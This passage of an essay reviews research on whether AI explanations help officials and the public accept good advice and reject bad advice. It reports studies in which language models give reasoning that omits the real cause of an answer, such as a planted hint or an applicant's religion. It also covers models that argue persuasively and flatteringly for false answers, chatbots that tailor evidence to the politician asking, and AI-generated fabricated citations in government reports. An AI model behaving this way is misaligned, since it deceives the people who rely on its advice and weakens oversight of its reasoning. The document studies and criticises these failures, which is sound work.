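*Seeing is Believing* (Doppalapudi, Rahman and Rosen, 2024) analysed the choices of 71 people who saw scatterplots of medical or credit data, coloured by what a model had predicted for each patient or borrower. In one task, participants chose between two models, each with its own plot. In the other, they accepted or rejected a recommendation about one person. The researchers invented the accuracy figures shown beside the plots. Participants favoured the model with the higher figure, and they accepted more recommendations when the figure was higher.

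This study measured choices, which are evidence of reliance, although the researchers describe them as signs of trust. It does not show that the plots helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The real models were about equally accurate, so people had little reason to prefer one plot to another, and anyone who believed the accuracy figures was right to use them. But an agency would be wrong to conclude from such a result that a chart had persuaded people, when they may have been responding mainly to the accuracy figure next to it.

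In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) gave 283 people a task that universities face, predicting which students will drop out in order to offer them extra support. Participants made a first choice for each of 15 students, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation. The others saw the importance of each fact about the student, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

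When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw a bar chart explanation had about five times the odds of switching to its answer as people who saw no explanation. Text explanations raised the odds by a factor of about six and a half, while highlights had no clear effect. The estimates are very imprecise, and the true multiple for bar charts could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 21. Across all formats, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

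Switching more often is useful only if people switch when the AI is right. Participants who had experience with AI and saw bar charts switched 53% of the time when the AI was right and 59% when it was wrong. Those with no experience who read the text switched 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. These groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but they show no sign that either format helped these people recognise the AI's mistakes.

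Many participants hardly read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of them, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. The AI's suggestion in that case had matched everyone's first choice, and participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own. Selten and colleagues feared that when officials and the system made the same error, the officials would miss it. Participants' final choices were right 72% of the time, about the same as the AI's 73%.

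Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations for predictive policing on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a place to patrol. They then saw an AI's choice and could change their own. The AI gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both.

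On a scale from −100 to 100, the officers who got both formats reported average trust of 61, compared with 41 for the other officers. There were only about three officers per format, so this difference may not hold for police officers in general. The officers who got both formats did not make correspondingly better decisions. Members of the public rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation, but no format significantly changed their reported trust in the AI or helped them follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. On average, the officers chose correctly in four rounds out of eight and the public in three. The AI was right in four, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its choice every time.

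The correct answers were somewhat artificial, because nobody can know for certain where police should have patrolled, so the researchers had to decide for each round. Some participants also objected to the system itself. The study takes its title from one participant's comment that explanations would not help anyone trust a fundamentally biased system. If that participant was right about the bias, an explanation that raised trust would have done harm.

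Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers in three ways and showed the resulting heat maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Ordinary training gave messy maps. Training on deliberately altered images gave cleaner ones, and adding a smoothing step made them more coherent. The students rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5. Average ratings were 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for training on altered images and 3.14 with smoothing added.

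The ordinary models with the messy maps were right about 90% of the time on the study's two image collections, while the models with cleaner maps were right about 80% of the time. The students therefore expressed the least trust in the most accurate models. This comparison is slightly unfair, because training on altered images made the models with cleaner maps much harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture, and some users would gladly give up accuracy for that. But the students judged maps of individual images without knowing which model had produced them. The ratings are evidence, as Bhusal and colleagues say, that people find the cleaner maps more trustworthy, but the study did not test whether the students could use the maps to tell a right classification from a wrong one.

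### Do charts persuade just by looking scientific?

Trust could rise in these studies because charts remind people of science, as Tal and Wansink (2014) argued in *Blinded with Science*. They reported that more people believed a drug was effective when its description included a simple graph, although the graph added no information.

Later researchers could not reproduce the result. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2018) reports four replications with a total of 623 people. Adding a chart to the description made it no more persuasive, and sometimes less. The chart may have slightly helped people understand the size of the drug's effect. Similarly, an experiment published in 2008 suggested that pictures of brains made articles about neuroscience more convincing, but *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael and colleagues, 2013) found little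 or no effect in ten replications with nearly 2,000 people.

The experiments on models also have mixed results. In the dropout study, written text was at least as persuasive as a bar chart with the same content, so the look of a chart cannot fully explain why people were persuaded. The age-guessing maps looked technical but did not significantly change how closely people followed the model. But Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words raised people's trust in a machine's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

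A more plausible explanation is that a picture reassures people when it seems to answer a question they already had. In a pilot for the AutoML study, a student who had tried several commercial products complained of having "no idea what was done to the data". A picture of the data or the process would seem to address that complaint. The drug graph in Tal and Wansink's experiment answered no question that the text had left open. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a picture could reassure people even if it answers their question badly.

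### When looking inside exposes a real flaw

The best-known success for visual inspection comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

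Participants first saw ten of an image classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. More than a third of the participants trusted it then, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each picture had affected the answer, trust dropped substantially. The study is more informative than a trust rating alone because it also measured whether people identified the flaw.

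The test was still small and easy. Everybody saw the predictions before the explanations, so some people might have worked out the problem just by thinking about it for longer. The test also had no good classifier for comparison, so an explanation that made people suspicious of every model would have looked just as successful.

Researchers have found other flaws in the same way outside experiments on trust. Salesforce's researchers saw from a chart of weights that their pandemic rule depended on how much time had passed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, though seeing the same weights did not help their participants catch the error.

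The researchers and the participants looked at the same numbers for different purposes. The researchers examined the whole model to learn where it would go wrong, while the participants priced one apartment at a time, and most of the prices they saw were reasonable. People who studied the husky classifier were also judging a whole model, and the snow appeared in one picture after another. People who guessed ages saw a new face each time, with a prediction that usually seemed about right.

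Inspection also requires the viewer to know what a sensible model would use. Anyone can see that snow does not make a dog a wolf, and an epidemiologist knows that the passage of time does not cause infections. It is much harder to say how much weight a model of school dropout should give to a region's unemployment rate. The picture may not reveal that an input is missing or that a welfare formula values health too little. Even an expert viewer gains little if the picture comes from a method that fails the randomisation tests, because the viewer is then studying the photograph and learning almost nothing about the model.

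Even a well-informed viewer can misinterpret a picture, as the Breakout tunnel shows. A suspicion therefore needs a test that could prove it wrong, though testing takes longer than looking at a chart. For the husky classifier, analysts could paste the same husky onto grass and onto snow and compare the answers. For the pandemic simulation, they could retrain the rule without the elapsed time and see whether it still performed well.

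### Who took part?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Chu, Spillner, Mehrotra and their colleagues studied more than 5,300 people in total, but recruited only 12 of them, the retired police officers, for their experience of making public decisions. The AutoML and 2026 heat-map studies used students. No one took part in any of this research as a minister, senior civil servant or elected official, and most tasks lasted seconds or minutes.

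Only an experiment with officials can show whether they would do better or worse than these participants. They might do better because they know their subject and will face the consequences of the decision. They might do worse because an official who has already announced a policy has a reason to find a supporting chart convincing.

The evidence so far favours giving somebody enough time to inspect a model before it goes into use, and telling them to look for faults. A minister who has ten minutes to approve a recommendation is in much the same position as the people pricing apartments. The fourth apartment experiment suggests that plainly warning the minister that a case is unlike those the model was built on would help more than showing a chart of the model's weights.

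## Can an explanation win trust that a recommendation has not earned?

Most ministers and citizens will never see a model's weights, and if they get its reasons at all, they will get them in words. A verbal explanation is easier to follow than a chart and can be just as misleading. The trust it wins is unearned if it would have persuaded people equally well when the recommendation was wrong.

### Explanations that persuade whatever they contain

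The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think a web shop or seller has defrauded them. It advises them whether to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two representative survey experiments with a mock version of the tool. In the first, 717 people received advice either without an explanation or with an account of how the algorithm worked, a reason for the particular advice, or both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on what to do instead, which raised trust a little further. The paper suggests that trust may rise simply because people notice the government's effort to explain.

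*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier summary of the two experiments, reports that every participant saw the same recommendation. This design isolates the effect of the explanation well, but it cannot show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. If the tool wrongly tells a victim of fraud not to file a report, a convincing explanation makes things worse.

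The kind of explanation may matter more than the paper's conclusion implies. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports an early result in which giving a reason for the particular advice raised trust substantially, while explaining the procedure raised it only slightly. Esther Nieuwenhuizen then added such reasons to the real tool's advice, for example that the police list a shop as trustworthy. Before the change, 72% of people whom the tool advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4% did so after reading a reason. The two figures are not comparable, because the 72% were real users who believed they had been cheated, and the 9.4% were survey participants using a mock tool.

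In 2025, Fang and colleagues repeated an older experiment on public decisions and again found that explaining an algorithm raised trust. However, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed because the algorithm's accessibility also mattered this time.

*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each person judged six algorithmic systems, in fields such as health, finance and public services, from a neutral description. Adding a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems make decisions. Most of this effect came from warmer attitudes to the systems, and less of it from changes in what people believed about them. Worries about privacy remained. An agency that publishes explanations to meet a transparency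 rule can therefore expect a little more goodwill, but should not assume that the public understands the system better.

All these explanations had some content. A stricter test uses a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, such as "the system recommends this because its analysis supports it". Few researchers have run this test. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results, which are mixed. In one study, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI. In another, they raised trust only when people thought that a human had written them. In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles by Poyiadzi and colleagues, people who got explanations they could act on did significantly better in later tests than people who got empty ones. Trust ratings can miss differences in quality that appear when people have to use an explanation.

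### Accurate summaries that give the wrong reasons

An explanation can contain plenty of information and match almost everything a model does, yet still hide why the model does it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed this with bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial. The study recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with these decisions. Above all, the students wanted a model to ignore race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

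The researchers built a model that did the opposite on both counts. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants in the test data. They showed each of 41 students either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
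|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With roughly ten students per row, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to dismiss. The researchers had even warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. I don't think the students were gullible, since they had no way to check the summary against the model.

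 The sensible response to an honest summary would have been much the same.

The experiment also calls into question judging a model by its list of inputs. A model that followed the rules in the most trusted summary would have made the same prediction as the real model for 98.2% of defendants. Most students would presumably have accepted it and rejected the real model, although the two would have kept nearly the same people in jail. If the real model is unfair to black defendants, the model that follows the summary probably is too.

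An explanation with perfect fidelity to a model can still mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two inputs that always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation cites the other, so the explanation's outputs always match the model's. Suppose a city's model selects welfare claims for investigation by flagging every foreign citizen and nobody else. Of the city's 1,000 claimants, 200 are foreign citizens, all of whom have lived there for less than five years, and the other 800 have all lived there for longer. A summary that reads "flags people who have lived here for less than five years" matches the model in all 1,000 cases, and most councillors would find it much easier to accept than the rule the model actually uses.

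The summary starts to fail when citizenship and length of residence no longer line up. Two years later, 80 of the foreign citizens have passed the five-year mark. According to the summary, the model should no longer flag them, but it still does, so fidelity falls to 92%. An analyst could find this mismatch without waiting two years by running the model on an invented claimant who is a citizen but arrived last year.

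Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore the model in a similar way. The students could ask how it treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted it. A sample of six is very weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that people need to choose some of the questions themselves.

### When the advice comes with fluent reasons

Language models can produce reasons for almost any recommendation in seconds. Many also display a "chain of thought", the text they generate while working towards an answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether this text helps people decide when to overrule the model.

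The 752 online participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a hidden formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who should get the job. The AI never received the personality fit rating. Participants did not see it for the first 20 candidates but did for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Participants always made their own choice before seeing the AI's.

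| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People relied less on the AI when they knew something it did not, as they should have. But those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less, and they benefited less from what only they knew. A police officer who knows that a bridge has closed, and must weigh that against a persuasive route plan, is in the same position. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than a short version.

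The loss is modest, and the table may exaggerate it. Showing the reasoning had slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was usually wise, so the groups that saw it had less room to improve. The task was also artificial, and Chen and colleagues note that experts might trust their own knowledge more or be more easily swayed by an AI that uses their profession's jargon.

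Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people much worse advice. They instructed a language model, GPT-4.5, to argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. In their third experiment, some of the 420 students discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Other students received only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer. In half the conditions, students learned the correct answer after each question.

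| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students learned to discount a bad adviser only when they received feedback. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was at least as persuasive as one with a perfect record (the 10-point difference could be chance). Overall, the adviser persuaded 42% of students when it conversed with them, compared with 17% when it gave only its answer. Some of this persuasion may have had little to do with argument, because flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

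Students could partly tell that an assistant was bad, but they didn't act on it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, they rated the consistently wrong assistant as wrong more often than they did the consistently right one. Yet on a final question they were unsure about, they adopted the bad assistant's answer 89% of the time and the good assistant's answer 90% of the time.

Jones and colleagues used trick questions and told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary chatbot should mislead people much less often. The finding about feedback is harder to dismiss, because a minister who takes advice on a climate target may still not know after fourteen years whether the advice was good, whereas a student can learn the answer to a physics puzzle in seconds.

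More explanation does not always mean more agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people with programming experience an AI's recommendation and asked them to accept or reject changes to a piece of software.

| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and detailed notes on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
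| Stated trust (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Followed the recommendation | 67% | 89% | 77% |

People said they trusted the fullest explanation most, but they followed the moderate one most often. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives readers more to object to. Every comment doubting the AI's reasoning came from people reading the detailed notes, and one person noticed that the argument contradicted the recommendation. However, the difference between the two kinds of explanation could be due to chance, and a programming error had distributed the tasks unevenly.

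The AI's recommendation also matched the software project's real decision every time, so the extra objections made people's decisions less accurate in this study. Nobody knows whether such objections would have helped people catch bad advice. An agency would have chosen the detailed version if it had measured only stated trust, but the moderate one if it had measured only agreement.

Experience with AI may help people resist a fluent explanation when the AI is wrong. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student dropouts, written explanations swayed newcomers to AI almost equally whether the AI was right or wrong. People with experience of AI switched to its answer 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. Both subgroups were small.

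A persuasive explanation could also discourage people from looking further. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more, while those who trusted it more used its explanations more. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that glib explanations today may lead people to ask for fewer explanations later. The fact-checking result is only a correlation and the argument is theoretical, but both describe a plausible way for misplaced trust to last.

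### Does the stated reasoning describe what produced the answer?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the reasoning a model displays is often not its actual working. Displayed reasoning may therefore be no more informative than a summary written afterwards.

In several of the cited experiments, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint evidently mattered, and a faithful account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, a model given a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4" produced a derivation that ended in 4. Researchers who traced its internal calculations found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made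 up a step to fit.

A model can give the right answer but wrongly describe how it got there. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the total, drawn from memorised patterns, with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one.

These are older models, and planted hints are an artificial test that may overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), summarising later work, reports that models trained to reason before answering are more faithful than others but far from perfect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints, and also reasoning that left out important parts of a decision.

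Leaving an influential factor out of an explanation matters most for public decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one detail in an application, such as the applicant's religion, and comparing the decisions. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant and approved the other. Its stated reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected application and a tolerable one in the approved application. Neither answer gave religion as a reason.

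Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing an applicant's religion flipped the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, and an official who read the file for only one version of an application would have seen a reasonable argument about debt. The official could detect the effect only by comparing the files for both versions.

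Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for a faithful account of a model's reasoning. Each stated step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the stated steps, the account should include every important cause, and the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning. They treat the last condition less strictly, because an account of bad reasoning can still be accurate.

An analyst can test a model's stated reasons to some extent without access to its internals. Suppose a chatbot recommends closing a rural bus route and gives low passenger numbers as the reason. The analyst doubles the passenger numbers and asks again. If the chatbot still recommends closure, passenger numbers were probably not the reason. The analyst then restores the numbers and changes a detail that should be irrelevant, such as which party runs the council. If this change repeatedly flips the recommendation,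 the stated reasoning has left something out.

An unfaithful account can still contain a good argument. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts also often misreport how they reached a judgement. A council can check for itself whether the bus route is empty, but it should not treat the chatbot's account as evidence that nothing else influenced the advice. Barez and colleagues found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent research papers on chains of thought relied on them in roughly this way.

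### Chatbots in government advice

Public records show that officials use chatbots, but much less about what they ask them. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2026) examined Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Redbox, an in-house British government chatbot that could summarise documents and draft briefings, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products had become freely available to departments.

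Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements may be narrowly true, but a minister's thoughts about digital policy are hard to separate from his job.

AlgorithmWatch also tested chatbots on the kind of request an official might make. One prompt asked for replies to two politicians' offices about regulating AI. The office of Saskia Esken (SPD, centre-left) favoured strong regulation, while that of Friedrich Merz (CDU, centre-right) worried about its costs. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution, both with "medium confidence".

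The emails contained each side's concerns as well as its name, so the test does not show that the name alone changed the answer. That distinction hardly matters to a minister who wants to know what the evidence supports. In another test, AlgorithmWatch changed only the organisation credited with an argument for nuclear power. The chatbot rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it was credited to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would rate it higher coming from the foundation, since an argument that persuades an opponent may be unusually good.

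Marsh stresses that the tests were small and that the chatbots did not always behave this way. The tests show a risk, but not how often it affects real advice. Marsh is also careful about the best-known allegation, that the Trump administration took the formula for its April 2025 tariffs from a chatbot. Several chatbots did suggest a matching formula, with warnings that it was crude, but Marsh calls the link unprovable.

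### Sources that do not exist

Invented references are easier to detect, because anyone can look for the paper. In April 2026, South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it. CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, reported in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations were fabricated. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said in a statement quoted by Scroll.in that the most likely explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification". The Next Web reported that Cabinet had approved the draft without anyone checking the references.

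Consultants have delivered similar work to governments. Deloitte's 237-page report on welfare for the Australian government, which cost $290,000, cited papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte acknowledged in a revised version that it had used generative AI. A Deloitte report on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador also contained false citations, which OECD's *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny* (2025) attributes to generative AI.

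Other cases are less clear. CISAC cites a count that found 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be incorrect, but that count includes broken links and other errors as well as invented sources. An American government report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. A false reference alone does not prove that a chatbot wrote it, since people also copy references carelessly.

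Readers trust a footnote partly because they assume somebody has read the source. Few check, although checking works quite well. Looking up ten of the South African draft's 67 citations at random would have given a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six false ones. Looking up all 67 would have taken perhaps a day or two.

Officials plan to remove the false references from the South African policy and reissue it with most of its proposals intact, according to Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered*. The proposals may well be sound on other grounds. But if they survive unchanged without those sources, they did not depend on them, and the sources mainly made the document look better researched than it was.

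### Honest persuasion also uses reasons

Officials still have good reason to explain themselves. A good doctor gives reasons for recommending an operation and expects the patient to trust the advice more as a result. Democratic argument works the same way, so a rise in trust after an explanation is not evidence of manipulation. But good intentions do not make an explanation reliable, because Deloitte's readers could believe in papers that did not exist even if nobody at Deloitte meant to deceive them.

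Whether a convincing explanation justifies trust depends partly on whether a bad recommendation would have come with an equally convincing one. Jones and colleagues' data allow a rough calculation. In the first conversations of their first two experiments, on questions that students had answered confidently, the assistant persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. If true and false advice were equally common, a student who had just been persuaded would have had a 60% chance of being right (84 ÷ 141), so being persuaded was weak evidence that the advice was true. On the final questions of the first experiment, which students were unsure about, the assistant persuaded 76% when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. The chance of being right was then 48%, so being persuaded was no evidence.

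An honest adviser's account of the evidence should also stay the same whoever is asking. An economist may stress jobs to one minister and prices to another, but should not tell each that the evidence favours that minister's party. Human advisers fail this test too, and a minister who suspects this can question two advisers together. An official using a chatbot can repeat the question as if working for the other party and compare the answers.

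The audience must also be able to dispute what it is told. *Beyond transparency* argues that common ways of explaining algorithms leave citizens dependent on experts and officials, and that explanations should instead help the public scrutinise how governments use these systems and establish who is responsible. By that standard, the Dutch police tool's rewritten advice is a good start. A person who reads that the police list a shop as trustworthy can reply that the shop was sold last week. Nobody could do that with only a general account of how the algorithm works. The reply is useful only if someone in the police reads it and has the authority to correct the list.

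## Which explanations help people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

A helpful explanation widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice, so researchers have to measure both rates to find out whether an explanation helps.

Suppose officials receive yes-or-no recommendations from a model. Without an explanation, they follow 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. Analysts then try two explanations.

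| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| **Gap** | **20 points** | **20 points** | **50 points** |
| Right decisions per 100, if 80 recommendations are right | 66 | 75 | 78 |
| Right decisions per 100, if 50 recommendations are right | 60 | 60 | 75 |

Explanation A makes officials more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it is good or bad, while B helps them tell the difference. The two are almost equally helpful when the model is right 80% of the time, but A's benefit disappears when the model is right only half the time. A would beat B only if the model were right more than seven times out of eight, and a ministry seldom knows whether its model is that accurate.

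The gap can be negative, as it was for one small group in Spillner and colleagues' dropout study. It also weights the two kinds of mistake equally, but a ministry that might close a hospital on bad advice would care more about the second row of the table than the first.

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) set a similar aim for the Dutch police in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*. They argue that an explanation should ideally give an officer reasons to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. They also regard explanation as only one of several influences on what the officer does.

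### The average effect of explanations

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pools 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, which would lift an average participant to about the 70th percentile. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the prediction alone, which would lift an average participant to about the 54th percentile.

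Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. The studies with a low risk of bias found a gain of 0.05, which could be due to chance, while those with a high risk found 0.28. No type of explanation clearly did best. Charts of influential inputs added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07 and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but these differences could also be due to chance.

Haag measured performance rather than the gap, so some of this small gain could come from explanations like A. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives an example of such explanations. Participants relied more on an AI when a language model explained its predictions, largely because they followed more of the wrong ones, and their accuracy did not change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing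 the AI's answer and 48.8% after then seeing its explanation, although their confidence rose. The AI was right about 76% of the time, and the researchers had told participants so.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Across 106 experiments, by MIT Sloan's count, the combination did worse on average. It tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

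*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind that result. The typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. When people got explanations without feedback, the person and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the estimate is imprecise (−0.18 to 0.48).

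None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the ten studies might explain the difference. But the pattern fits Jones and colleagues' finding about feedback and bad advisers, and it is discouraging for ministers, who seldom get feedback soon enough to learn from it.

These averages mix good ideas with bad ones, so this section considers the main proposals separately. It compares them using a hypothetical case in which an energy ministry can spend its budget on either insulation grants or heat-pump subsidies, and a model recommends heat pumps because they would cut household emissions more by 2040.

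### Making the answer cheap to check

Some explanations make an AI's answer easier to check than the problem is to solve, just as a sudoku can take half an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people check the advice if the explanation makes checking easier or more worthwhile than simply trusting it.

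Many explanations may fail because they don't make the advice easier to check. A chart of a model's weights, for example, doesn't help people work out more quickly what an apartment should cost. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people were less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution, and even less likely when they saw all of it. In another experiment it cites, people found it easier to verify a data analysis when the software split the work into steps and assumptions that they could edit.

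All these tasks had answers that participants could check on the spot. Nobody can check today whether heat pumps will cut emissions more by 2040, but officials can check some of the premises. Suppose that, according to the explanation, heat pumps will do so only if the country has 20,000 trained installers by 2030. An official finds within minutes that it has 4,000 and trains 1,000 a year, which puts the recommendation in serious doubt.

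A successful check is weaker evidence than a failed one. Even if the country has enough installers, the model could still be wrong about electricity prices. An explanation should therefore show officials the premises that would reverse the recommendation if false, not just those that are easy to confirm.

### Putting the evidence next to the advice

*Show me the evidence* gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read reasons for its level of certainty, and a third got no reasons.

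| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| **Gap** | **36.6 points** | **39.3 points** | **37.3 points** |

The gap was wide in every group, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. So the written reasons did not help people tell good advice from bad, but they did no clear harm, unlike the fluent explanations in some other experiments.

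The documents may explain why the gap was so wide. Participants named them as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. People without written reasons were more likely to open every document, perhaps to make up for not having those reasons. But all three groups could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how large the gap would have been without them.

The study does suggest that people are more likely to read sources when they are convenient to open. When earlier researchers put sources behind links, only 10 to 28% of people clicked. In this study the documents opened in the same window, and 64% of participants read both for every claim. But these participants had also come to check facts and had up to five minutes for each one, which may explain part of the difference.

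Some participants took statistics as a sign that a document came from a respectable source, though the researchers had removed all information about sources. The researchers also warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

The energy ministry could show the recommendation beside the relevant page of the field trial that supplied its estimate of savings. An official might notice that the trial covered only new houses, while most of the country's houses are old. The official can check whether the model used the trial properly before anyone knows the outcome. To guard against cherry-picking, the official should also see the trials that the model left out. Officials can use the evidence to spot a bad argument more easily than to confirm a good forecast, because no document can show how households will behave in 2040.

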